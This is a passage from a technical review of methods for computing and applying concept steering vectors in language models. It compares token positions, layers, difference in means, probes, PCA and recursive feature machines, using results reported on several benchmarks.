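Whether a vector works can depend on the choice of token, even among tokens that can all reflect the whole prompt. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that harm and refusal dominate at different positions. Davarmanesh and colleagues provide the largest test, with 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, divided into five classes of roughly 100: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and places a person might love.

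After the concept prefix and the statement, the chat template ends every prompt with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the prompts, the binary labels and the formula (the recursive feature machine, RFM) fixed and changed only the token they used. The table gives the success rates for steering the model with the resulting vectors.

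| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Expertise | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

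For fears, success ranged from 9.3% to 74.5% depending only on which token was used. Someone who had tried only the word "assistant" might have concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears. The opening marker would be the wrong choice for moods, though, because the closing marker reached 99.0% there.

The last row comes from a rule that selects a token separately at each layer. The idea is that a token that pays a lot of attention to the prefix is likely to hold information about the concept. At layer ℓ, the selected token is

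t(ℓ) = argmax over t of [ max over p of Σⱼ A(ℓ)[t, j] ]

The sum is the total attention from token t to the prefix, which is also the graded label. The rule computes this sum for each of the four candidates in every prompt p that has a prefix, then selects the candidate with the highest single value. Trying every combination would be infeasible, since four candidates at each of 32 layers allow 4³² combinations, about 18 quintillion.

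The rule raised the average to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the closing marker that Beaglehole and colleagues had used at every layer. Part of this gain is due to the closing marker being a poor default, since the opening marker alone reaches 61.3%. A stricter baseline, the best fixed token for each class chosen with hindsight, averages 73.5%. Nearly all of the rule's advantage over this baseline comes from fields of expertise, where it scores 24 points higher.

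The choice of token mattered more than the choice of formula in this test. With the closing marker, the difference in means had a success rate of 42.1% and RFM had 49.3%. With tokens chosen by attention, the success rate for the difference in means rose to 74.4%, well above that of RFM with any fixed token.

The rule is still a heuristic. Because it uses the highest value over all prompts, one unusual prompt can decide the choice. If one token gives the prefix 50%, 10% and 10% of its attention in three prompts, and another gives it 30% each time, the rule selects the first token, although the second has the higher average. Yet selecting by the average did worse, with a success rate of 73.1% overall. For places, its success rate was 52.7%, compared with 77.9% when selecting by the highest value.

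Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried selecting the token whose activation changes most when the prompt has a prefix. This helped less, perhaps because a prefix moves all later tokens to new positions, which changes their activations regardless of the concept.

Attention at one layer doesn't fully show what a token's activation contains. Information from the prefix may have arrived at an earlier layer and stayed in the residual stream, or come through another token that had attended to the prefix. The rule also requires a prefix that introduces the concept, which a story that shows honesty through its whole plot doesn't have.

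### Residual stream, MLP and attention heads

Wehner and colleagues compare the residual stream to the memory of a running program, whereas the output of an MLP or attention head reflects the computation at one layer. A concept vector computed from the stream therefore combines the contributions of all earlier layers. Since averaging and subtracting preserve sums, one can separate them:

v(ℓ) = Δe + Σ (Δa(b) + Δm(b))

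Each Δ is a difference in means between the positive and negative texts: Δe for the embeddings, Δa(b) for the attention output of layer b and Δm(b) for its MLP output. The sum runs over all layers before ℓ.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured these parts for 259 concept pairs. In layers 8 to 21 of Qwen3-8B, attention supplied most of the growth in the concept vector, while the MLP's part typically pointed against the vector already in the stream and partly cancelled what attention had built up. Adding an honesty vector computed from the MLP output at layer 12 to the residual stream would therefore probably lower the stream's own score for honesty. A vector should go back into the component it came from, unless a test shows that it also works elsewhere.

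Researchers can also select individual attention heads within a layer. Each head has its own attention weights and adds its own output to the residual stream, so a researcher can compute a vector for every head and keep only some of them. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 to make a model's answers more truthful. According to Wehner and colleagues, Li's team changed only the heads whose activations let a probe predict the labels accurately. Changing fewer heads is meant to reduce side effects, but this approach assumes that the concept is represented mainly in the selected heads.

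Todd et al. (2024) selected heads by their causal effect on a task rather than by probe accuracy, which does not show that a head influences the answer.

When a researcher selects among many heads, some will also score well by chance. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads. Suppose none of them carries information about the label, and a researcher tests one probe per head on 100 texts, half positive and half negative. About 29 probes will still be right at least 60% of the time, and about two will reach 65%. On new texts, the accuracy of all these probes would fall to around 50%.

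### Layers for detection and layers for steering

One run of the model gives the activations at every layer, so researchers commonly compute a vector for each layer and decide afterwards which to use. For detection, they can train or test a probe at each layer and pick the most accurate. For steering, they can add each layer's vector while the model answers held-out prompts, and compare the answers. Comparing layers for steering takes much longer because the model must generate new text for every layer and steering strength.

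The choice of layer often has little effect on detection. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested ten depths in three models for three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment. The results varied little from three eighths of the way through the model onwards, and the layer used in the main experiments was never more than 0.006 AUROC below the best one. Differences of this size are hard to tell from noise. If a probe has an accuracy of 95% on 200 held-out texts, chance alone gives that figure a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

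This may help explain why the best detection layer varies so much. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied three models that process text, images and sound. The best layers for steering all lay between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layers for probes fell outside that range, at 29%, 81% and 100%. The study concludes that reading and steering are distinct operations. That may be right, but if probe accuracy is nearly the same across layers, small fluctuations could also scatter the probes' best layers.

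Scherbakov and colleagues found smaller gaps in three language models. They measured detection by how well a vector classified held-out stories and how clearly the scores of individual tokens separated the poles. They measured steering by having a judge model rate how strongly the answers expressed the concept.

| Model | Best for stories | Best for tokens | Best for steering | Within 10% of the best steering score |
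|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 22 | 23 | 19 | 16–24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13–18 |
| gemma-2-9b (42 layers) | 22 | 24 | 22 | 20–27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the best layer for classifying stories was also the best for steering. Every detection layer in the table falls within the range of layers that steered nearly as well as the best one tested, so choosing a layer by detection would have weakened steering only slightly, if at all. However, the steering tests covered only the middle third of each model's layers, so they would have missed any better layer outside that range.

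Detection and steering can favour different layers, because detection needs the information to be present at the chosen layer, while steering needs later layers to turn the change into different words. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the residual stream carries an added vector forward to every later layer, but that those layers may add something that cancels it. The middle MLPs can shrink a vector added too early, and few layers remain to act on one added near the end.

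Scherbakov and colleagues used this explanation to predict the best layer for steering each model. They estimated from the original stories how much each layer shrinks or amplifies the concept vector, without looking at any steered answers. The predicted best layers were 19, 15 and 23, compared with 19, 14 and 22 in the steering tests. This supports the explanation well, though the evidence comes from only three models of similar size.

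Cancellation can also make a valid vector appear ineffective. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at layer 9 with a probe's weights did not change the model's behaviour, although probes worked about as well as possible there. The activations shifted at that layer, but the shift disappeared a few layers later. Steering a range of layers instead made the effect last until the output. A failed steering test at a single layer is therefore weak evidence against a vector. Scherbakov and colleagues steered successfully at single layers, so the problem does not always arise.

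Davarmanesh and colleagues also use attention to choose several layers at once. At each layer, they check whether the selected token attends to the prefix more than expected by chance. They shuffle the token's attention weights across the prompt 500 times and count an attention head as significant if at most 1% of the shuffles give the prefix as much weight as it really received. A layer's score is the average number of significant results over heads and prompts.

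In a test with 25 concepts, steering the highest-scoring layers worked much better than steering the lowest-scoring ones. But steering every layer except the first worked best for the 8B model, so selecting layers by score brought no gain there. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers gave the best result, and steering roughly half of them did comparably well.

The scores also suggest that no fixed depth suits all models. They were highest around layers 5 to 20 in Llama-3.1-8B and near the end in two Qwen2.5 models. In Llama-3.3-70B, they were generally high in an early group of layers, with a further peak around layers 65 to 75 for personas and places. The habit of using the middle layer may therefore work for small models but fail for larger ones.

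### Choosing on some texts and testing on others

Four token positions, three components and 32 layers give 384 possible vectors. If a researcher tests them all on the same texts and reports the highest accuracy, that figure will be too high on average, because part of the best score is usually luck. To avoid this, the researcher can use one set of texts to compute the vectors, another to choose among them and a third to measure the chosen vector's accuracy.

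The error from choosing a direction and reporting its results on the same data depends on the number of candidates and the size of the test. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* first chose the best direction at each layer on the held-out data it used for its results. Choosing on one half of that data and reporting on the other changed almost nothing. The error can be large when there are many candidates and few texts, as in the attention-head example.

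Zou and colleagues chose the layer for their science-question vectors using only 25 extra examples. With that few, a measured accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so they may well have missed the best layer. But this selection could not inflate the TruthfulQA score, because it did not use the test questions.

Steering strength needs the same care as the layer. In the comparison of tokens, Davarmanesh and colleagues again counted each question's best answer, this time over six strengths. If each strength succeeded 30% of the time and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the six would succeed 88% of the time. Outcomes at neighbouring strengths are surely correlated, so the actual inflation is smaller. Still, a user who must choose one strength in advance should expect lower rates than those in the table. The comparison between tokens is less affected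 because every token had the same six chances. The attention rule also selects its tokens without using the test questions, whereas one can identify the best fixed token only after seeing the results.

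## Computing the operator from labelled activations

The common formulas can produce perpendicular vectors from the same labelled activations because each uses a different criterion. One gives the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears, another the direction that best predicts the labels, and a third the direction along which the activations vary most.

### Difference in means

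The difference in means, μ+ − μ−, has no settings to tune, and it provides a length as well as a direction. Adding it once moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one, so researchers can use its length as a natural unit of steering strength.

The subtraction discards all information about how the activations spread around their averages. If the positive set averages (1, 0) and the negative set (−1, 0), the vector is (2, 0) whether the sets form two tight clusters or overlap almost completely. For normally distributed sets with the same covariance, the vector is guaranteed to be the best linear detector only if the activations spread equally in all directions. A few extreme texts can also pull an average away from the rest of its set, and the next section describes versions that are less sensitive to them.

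### Linear probes

A linear probe is trained to predict the labels. Logistic regression, the most common kind, gives each activation h a probability of being positive,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Linear regression fits w·h + b to the labels 1 and 0 by least squares. In both cases the weights w, usually scaled to length 1, serve as the concept vector.

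With two classes, linear regression gives the same direction as a classical formula, the linear discriminant:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ+ − μ−)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. With enough data, logistic regression approaches the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with equal covariance.

Suppose that the difference in means is (2, 0) and that the covariance within each class is

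Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Both entries then have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so the discriminant points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference in means.

The negative weight on the second entry can help even though that entry has the same average in both classes and cannot predict the label by itself. Suppose the first entry rises with both honesty and text length, while the second rises only with length. A long text then has a high first entry whether or not it is honest, and subtracting 0.8 times the second entry corrects for this.

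| Vector | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| (1, −0.8) | 2 | 0.6 | 95% |

The last column assumes normal distributions and a threshold halfway between the averages. The gap is the same for both vectors, but the discriminant removes much of the noise.

Real activations have thousands of entries, and a study may have only a few hundred texts. A flat boundary can then separate the texts under almost any labelling, even a random one, and Σ has no inverse. Researchers therefore penalise large weights or stop the training early, and both choices change the direction. Adding λ to each diagonal entry of Σ changes the discriminant in the example to (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). Its angle to the difference in means shrinks from 39 degrees to 22 at λ = 1 and to 5 at λ = 9.

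Early stopping has a similar effect. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that when a classifier's weights start near zero, the first training step points roughly along the difference in means. If the weights start at exactly zero and the classes are equally large, the step points exactly that way, because it adds the activation of every positive text and subtracts that of every negative text with equal weight. So two studies that both used logistic regression may have computed quite different vectors.

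### Predicting the label and following the concept

In the example, the discriminant detects the concept better than the difference in means, but it describes the change from negative to positive texts less well. Adding (2, −1.6), which points along the discriminant, to the average negative activation (−1, 0) gives (1, −1.6). The first entry is now right for a positive text. But among positive texts whose first entry is 1, the second entry averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the steered activation is 2.7 standard deviations too low. The model would then process an honest text with a length signal that honest texts hardly ever produce. Adding the difference in means instead gives (1, 0), the average positive activation.

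A probe's weights measure the concept and correct for whatever disturbs the measurement. The difference in means is the change in average activation with the label, including any change due to confounds. The two directions are the same only if multiplying by the covariance Σ leaves the direction of the difference in means unchanged, for example when the activation's entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A researcher who has only the probe can recover the direction of the difference in means by multiplying the probe's weights by Σ. In the example, Σ·(1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which again points along the first axis.

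Beaglehole and colleagues raise the same problem with translation. A classifier can trivially tell English from Chinese by the characters, and there is no obvious reason why adding the direction it finds to the activations should turn English into Chinese. In their experiments it often did. They call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question.

### Principal components of paired differences

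Zou and colleagues start from contrastive pairs. For each pair i, they subtract the negative activation from the positive one to get a difference δᵢ. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most.

Applied directly, this would discard what the researcher wants to find. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs, and the average of the paired differences is the difference in means. For functions such as lying, Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference, using (−1)ⁱδᵢ as input. The average is then close to zero, and the shift between the classes stays in the data as variance. For many pairs, the matrix that PCA analyses is approximately

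Cov(δ) + δ̄δ̄ᵀ

where δ̄ is the average difference before the flips.

This works only if the shift is large compared with the other differences within pairs. Suppose the paired differences average (2, 0), with a variance of 0.5 in the first entry and 9 in the second. The flips raise the variance along the first axis to 0.5 + 2² = 4.5 and leave the second at 9. The first principal component is therefore (0, 1), perpendicular to the difference in means. Positive and negative texts have the same average along it, so if the sets differ only in their averages, it would detect the concept no better than chance. Adding it would not move negative texts towards positive ones.

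If the variance along the second axis were 3, the flipped differences would vary most along the first axis, where their variance would be 4.5, and PCA would find the shift. Without the flips, the variance along the first axis would be only 0.5, so PCA would still miss the shift.

Leaving out the centring step has the same effect as flipping the signs. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a Python toolkit for steering vectors, chooses the unit vector w that maximises Σ(δᵢ·w)². Reversing a difference δᵢ doesn't change (δᵢ·w)², so no flips are necessary. The toolkit uses PCA by default and offers the difference in means as an option.

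PCA may have an advantage when the prompt evokes the concept strongly in some pairs and hardly at all in others. The differences then vary along the concept direction, which makes that direction easier to find, and pairs with a strong response count for more. But PCA discards both the length of the shift and its sign.

### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM), the method that Beaglehole and colleagues use, alternates between fitting a nonlinear function to the labels and finding which directions influence that function most.

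The first step fits a predictor that scores a new activation by its similarity to the training activations:

f(h) = Σ αᵢ K(h, hᵢ), with K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

K is 1 when two activations are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by L. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards that distance, and at the start all directions count equally. The method fits the weights αᵢ so that f reproduces the labels.

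The second step computes the gradient of f at every training activation, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction most, and combines the gradients into a new M:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

This matrix, M, is the average gradient outer product. Directions that strongly affect the predictions have large values in M, so the next round gives them more weight. After a few rounds, the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction with the largest value, becomes the concept vector. Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept.

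A curved predictor can identify a concept that linear methods miss. For example, the concept might be strong feeling of any kind, with positive activations at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and no linear probe can separate them. The function f(h) = h₁²/4, where h₁ is the first entry, predicts all four labels correctly. Its gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at the positive activations and zero at the negative ones. These gradients would cancel in a plain average, but their outer products don't depend on sign. Averaging the outer products over all four activations gives M = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]], which picks out the first axis.

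Reducing the result to one vector loses much of what the curved predictor learned. Adding (2, 0) makes a negative text positive, but it also moves the positive text at (−2, 0) to (0, 0), where the predictor scores it as negative. Steering with an RFM vector therefore still relies on the concept growing roughly along a line. Detection can keep more of what the predictor learned, because Beaglehole and colleagues can use several eigenvectors from every layer and train a final predictor on all the resulting scores. Their operator is then a set of directions plus a rule for combining them.

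### Matrices and affine maps

A concept vector shifts every activation by the same amount. An affine map, h′ = A·h + b, can also stretch or rotate the activations, and so can match the spread of the positive set as well as its average. To do both, it has to satisfy

A Σ− Aᵀ = Σ+ and b = μ+ − Aμ−

where Σ− and Σ+ are the covariances of the two sets. If these are equal, A can be the identity matrix, and the map just adds the difference in means. The extra machinery therefore pays off only if the concept changes how activations vary, as well as where they are centred.

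Some methods simplify the map by treating each entry separately. Linear-AcT, one of the methods Xenos and colleagues tested, matches each entry's distribution in the reference set to its distribution in the target set, then fits a straight line to the matched values. If an entry averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in negative texts, and 3 with a standard deviation of 2 in positive ones, the line is h′ = 3 + 2h. This line moves −1 to 1 and +1 to 5, whereas adding the difference in means would move them to 2 and 4. Because the method fits each entry separately, it cannot reproduce a change in the correlation between entries.

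Other operators describe the region that a concept's activations occupy. Wehner and colleagues point to work by Postmus and Abreu, who use a matrix called a conceptor:

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, with R = (1/n) Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ

Multiplying an activation by C mostly preserves its components along directions in which the concept's activations are large, and shrinks the others. With α = 1, a component keeps 90% of its size along a direction with a mean square of 9, and 33% along one with a mean square of 0.5. A conceptor computed only from positive texts also preserves directions in which activations are large for every text, so making it specific to the concept requires centring the activations or comparing them with those from other texts.

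Estimating a matrix takes a lot of data. For activations with 4,096 entries, a full matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a vector. With a few hundred texts, most of the numbers in the matrix depend on the penalty or simplification the researcher chose.

### Im and Li's argument for the difference in means

Im and Li start from the purpose of steering, which in their framework is to turn negative activations into positive ones. They measure how well a vector v does this by the average squared distance between each steered negative activation and its positive partner:

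L(v) = E|h+ − h− − v|²

They prove that the difference in means minimises this error for any set of contrastive pairs whose averages are finite. The reason is visible when one splits the error into two parts:

L(v) = E|δ − δ̄|² + |δ̄ − v|²

The first part does not depend on v, and the second is zero when v equals the average difference δ̄. This holds without assuming normal distributions or equal covariances.

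The best vector under the theorem can still leave a large error. For the paired differences with variances of 0.5 and 9, adding nothing leaves an error of 13.5, and adding the optimal vector (2, 0) leaves 9.5. The theorem covers only fixed shifts, so an affine map can do better. Measuring error by distance also assumes that errors of the same size matter equally in every direction. Later layers may respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others, in which case the vector that minimizes distance in activation space may not produce the best answers.

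Im and Li also make a geometric argument against PCA. In the ideal case, every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The difference in means then recovers that vector exactly, but the paired differences have no variance, so PCA cannot identify a direction. This is true of the formula they analyse, which has no sign flips. With the flips that Zou and colleagues use, all the variance in this case would lie along the vector, and PCA would recover its direction.

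They tested the theory on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal and seeking wealth. Every method used the residual stream at layer 13, and they chose the steering strength using a validation set. The table gives the average probability of the answer letter that shows the behaviour, averaged here over the seven behaviours.

| Method | Steering towards the behaviour | Steering away from it |
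|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 71.1% | 22.6% |
| PCA of paired differences | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| PCA of all activations | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| Classifier | 56.2% | 33.1% |

The difference in means did best for every behaviour in both directions, but the vectors also differed in length. Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length 1 and multiplied them by at most 3, while the difference in means kept its natural length. They note that the classifier's vector had a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter. A wider range of strengths might have brought the classifier's results much closer to those of the difference in means. It would probably have helped PCA less, since in their plot for one behaviour the difference between the two classes was almost at right angles to the PCA vector.

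On open-ended questions, the ranking was less clear. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10, and Im and Li compared the ratings after steering towards each behaviour with those after steering away from it. The difference in means had the larger effect for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three. But the classifier had the larger average effect, 1.65 points against 1.09, mainly because of an effect of 7.58 points on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

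The theorem also does not cover activations that are already positive. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the right letter, adding the difference in means lowered that letter's probability by 27 percentage points on average, while adding the classifier's vector raised it by 8. The difference in means still performed better overall because it corrected so many of the other answers. Im and Li did not test any of the vectors on new kinds of text.

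### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) removed the problem of length by scaling almost all the vectors to length 1 and trying 14 strengths for each. It tested 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model wrote the positive responses, and the negative ones were the tested model's ordinary responses to other instructions.

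For detection, the test set also included hard negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in another sense. For steering, a judge model scored the answers with the same combination of concept, instruction and fluency ratings that Xenos and colleagues later used. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using five instructions and measured the score on five others.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
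|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA of random differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive activations | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high for steering. One would expect this if the probe's weights include corrections that help measurement but do harm when added to an activation. The result doesn't prove this explanation, because Wu and colleagues scaled the steering strengths by each vector's highest score on the test texts, so they did not test the same range of shifts for each method.

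The detection results are weak evidence about which vector represents a concept best, because the texts contain plenty of verbal clues: a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. Every formula that uses only activations has low steering scores. The vector trained for both tasks did much better at steering because it was also trained to make the positive responses more probable, which is a form of output optimisation.

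### Comparisons that favour recursive feature machines

*Aggregate and conquer*, by Beaglehole and colleagues, compared RFM with other formulas on tests for false, harmful and toxic content. A later version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, appeared in Science in February 2026, as MIT News reported. The figures below come from the earlier version and are F1 scores for the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are positive and the share of positive texts that the detector flags.

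| Test | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression | PCA of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers (HaluEval) | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.808 |
| Other hallucinations, same directions | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 | 0.629 |
| Hallucinations (FAVA) | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 | 0.320 |
| Harmful requests (AgentHarm) | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.667 |
| Toxic messages (ToxicChat) | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 | 0.160 |
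| Untruthful answers (TruthGen) | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.850 |

RFM did best in three of the six tests, and linear regression or logistic regression did best in the other three. The second row shows how well directions learned from one kind of hallucination work on others. Logistic regression was the best method on the original task but the worst on the new one, with an accuracy of 71% compared with 82% for RFM, apparently because it had learned something specific to the original texts.

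Combining layers sometimes mattered more than the choice of formula. On ToxicChat, using RFM both at each layer and to combine the layers raised RFM's F1 from 0.566 to 0.722, a larger gain than any from switching between RFM and a linear probe at a single layer. These tests did not include the difference in means as a detector.

Beaglehole and colleagues asked two models to restate Python programs and added vectors meant to make them write JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. RFM had the best ratings, and linear and logistic regression also beat the difference in means and PCA. PCA produced no valid translations. To check GPT-4o's ratings, they ran 15 programs with the top rating. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other needed only one bracket removed. For translation between human languages, all five methods succeeded about equally well.

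The vectors for the two Newtons differed too. With the RFM vector for Cam Newton, Llama-3.1-8B described a football player. With the PCA vector it described a basketball champion, and with the linear regression vector it credited Newton with inventing the first baseball. This is only one answer per vector, but the answers suggest that the PCA and linear regression vectors represented something like American sport more than a particular person.

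### Why the rankings differ

Studies often use the same name for different calculations. For example, several cite Zou and colleagues for a PCA method but apply it to different inputs.

| Study | Input to the analysis | The average shift between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Paired differences with alternating signs | Counts as variance |
| Siddique and colleagues | Paired differences without centring | Counts as variance |
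| Im and Li | Paired differences, with no sign flips in the formula | Disappears when PCA subtracts the average |
| Wu and colleagues | Differences between random tokens, each scaled to length 1 | Counts only in pairs with different labels |
| Xenos and colleagues | Positive activations minus the negative average | Counts, together with all variation among positive texts |

For AxBench, Wu and colleagues paired tokens from unrelated texts, so most of the variation in the differences within pairs probably came from words and topics. PCA's low scores on AxBench therefore don't show how well it works on close pairs.

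Xenos and colleagues (2026) compared methods on the same collection of concepts as AxBench and found part of its ranking reversed. The table gives their steering scores for AxBench, from 0 to 2, and for basic emotions, from 0 to 100. SEA is a matrix method that keeps directions associated with the positive set and drops those associated with the negative set.

| Method | AxBench, Qwen3-8B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | Emotions, Qwen3-8B | Emotions, Gemma-2-9B |
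|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.15 | 0.17 | 19.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference in means | 0.41 | 0.48 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| PCA of positive activations | 0.49 | 0.53 | 63.1 | 77.5 |
| SEA | 0.23 | 0.24 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.58 | 0.48 | 50.9 | 51.6 |

In Gemma-2-9B, Xenos and colleagues found that PCA scored slightly higher than the difference in means, 0.53 to 0.48. Wu and colleagues, working one layer earlier in the same model, had found 0.128 for PCA and 0.322 for the difference in means. One likely reason the results differ is that Xenos and colleagues average the activations over each text before any calculation. Averaging removes much of the variation between words, which can otherwise dominate the principal components. They also use several components instead of one and tune the settings for each concept. Their own method, which a later section explains, beat all the others in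 the table.

The affine map shows no consistent advantage. Linear-AcT had the highest score in the table for AxBench in Qwen3-8B, but it did much worse than the difference in means on emotions in both models, even though it changes several layers and the other methods change only one. On emotions, SEA did barely better than no steering. Keeping more information about the covariance evidently does not guarantee better steering.

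Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the choice of token at which activations are recorded strongly affected how well RFM vectors steered, and they report a similar trend for PCA, the difference in means and both kinds of regression. If a study uses only one position, its ranking of the formulas may therefore partly reflect how well each one suits that position.

The best method also depends on the kind of data. *SwordBench* (2026) tests concept vectors in models that process images. Probes and other trained vectors did best on complex real-world images, but on simpler ones, such as photos with a watermark or added noise, statistical methods such as the difference in means often steered better despite lower detection scores. On one measure of steering, the PCA method of Zou and colleagues was the only one that consistently reached the optimum for watermarks. PCA finds the right direction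 when the concept is the largest source of variation in the data, as a watermark added to otherwise ordinary photos may well be.

A method's benchmark score can depend on how the experimenters apply it. Wu and colleagues took each concept's direction from existing automatic descriptions, and sparse autoencoders averaged only 0.165 for steering in their tests. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices, averaged 0.615. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used labelled examples to select and describe the sparse autoencoder directions, and they report results close to LoRA's.

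## Sample size and wrong labels

Two researchers who follow the same recipe with different texts will get different vectors, but the vectors get closer together as the researchers use more texts. The number of texts a researcher needs depends on whether the vector only has to separate positive from negative texts or must also point in a reproducible direction.

### Classification improves before the direction settles

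Scherbakov and colleagues measured both on their story pairs. They computed vectors from randomly drawn stories and used them to classify other stories, again scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also compared the directions of vectors from separate draws. For each of three models, they took the median over all 1,036 pairs of concept and antagonist, and the table gives the range of those medians.

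| Stories per pole | AUROC | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

With eight stories per pole, the vectors already classify fairly well, although two of them are typically more than 60 degrees apart.

To see how this is possible, write a vector as d + ε, where d is the difference in means that unlimited texts would give and ε is the sampling error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors of two independent vectors are usually close to perpendicular to each other and to d. The cosine between the vectors is then roughly

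cos ≈ |d|² / (|d|² + |ε|²) = 1 / (1 + T/N)

Here N is the number of texts per pole, and T is the total variance of the two sets divided by |d|². Values of T between about 9 and 13 reproduce the cosines in both rows of the table.

Each vector is closer to d than to the other vector, because it differs from d only by its own sampling error. Its cosine with d is the square root of the cosine between the two vectors, or about 0.65 for eight stories. If d separates the poles by four standard deviations and texts vary equally in all directions, a vector with that cosine still separates them by 2.6, and AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.97. The measured loss is larger, probably because texts vary much more in some directions than in others, and the sampling error is largest in the directions where they vary most.

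A small sample can therefore be enough to build a detector but not to compare concepts. If two researchers each computed an honesty vector from eight stories per pole, a cosine of 0.43 between the vectors would be no evidence that they had found different concepts.

Vectors from separate sets of 250 stories per pole had a median cosine of 0.988 to 0.990. This and the earlier figure of at least 0.994 for the two halves of the corpus correspond to a T of only about 2.5 to 3. Scherbakov and colleagues kept the two stories from each setup together in these larger sets, but drew the two poles independently for the smaller samples. When both stories from a setup are in the sample, anything the setup contributes to both cancels out. By this estimate, one matched pair of stories is worth about four unmatched pairs.

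Concepts also differ in how many stories they need. Pairs about leadership styles converged quickly in all three models, while pairs about honour and shame converged slowly. A small pilot can show which pairs need more stories, since the pairs whose vectors classified best with eight stories per pole also tended to have the most reproducible directions in large samples (rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82).

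Enlarging only one of the two sets removes only part of the error. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, for a fixed set of concept examples, the variance of the difference in means falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random comparison examples grows, but the error from the concept examples remains. If both sets vary equally and start at the same size, even unlimited comparison texts would only halve the total error variance. For the same reason, when Kim and colleagues tested their method by repeating the training with new random photos, consistent results did not show that new photos of striped things would give the same vector.

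### Agreement among the paired differences

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that predict whether steering will work. Braun used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of two-option questions, each set covering one behaviour, such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one. For each behaviour, Braun averaged the differences within 250 pairs of activations at layer 13, added the resulting vector to the model's activations, and tested it on 500 other questions.

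The main predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine between each paired difference δᵢ and the vector δ̄ computed from them:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(δᵢ, δ̄)

Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of all questions, with rates from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. Behaviours with higher agreement had fewer such questions and larger steering effects.

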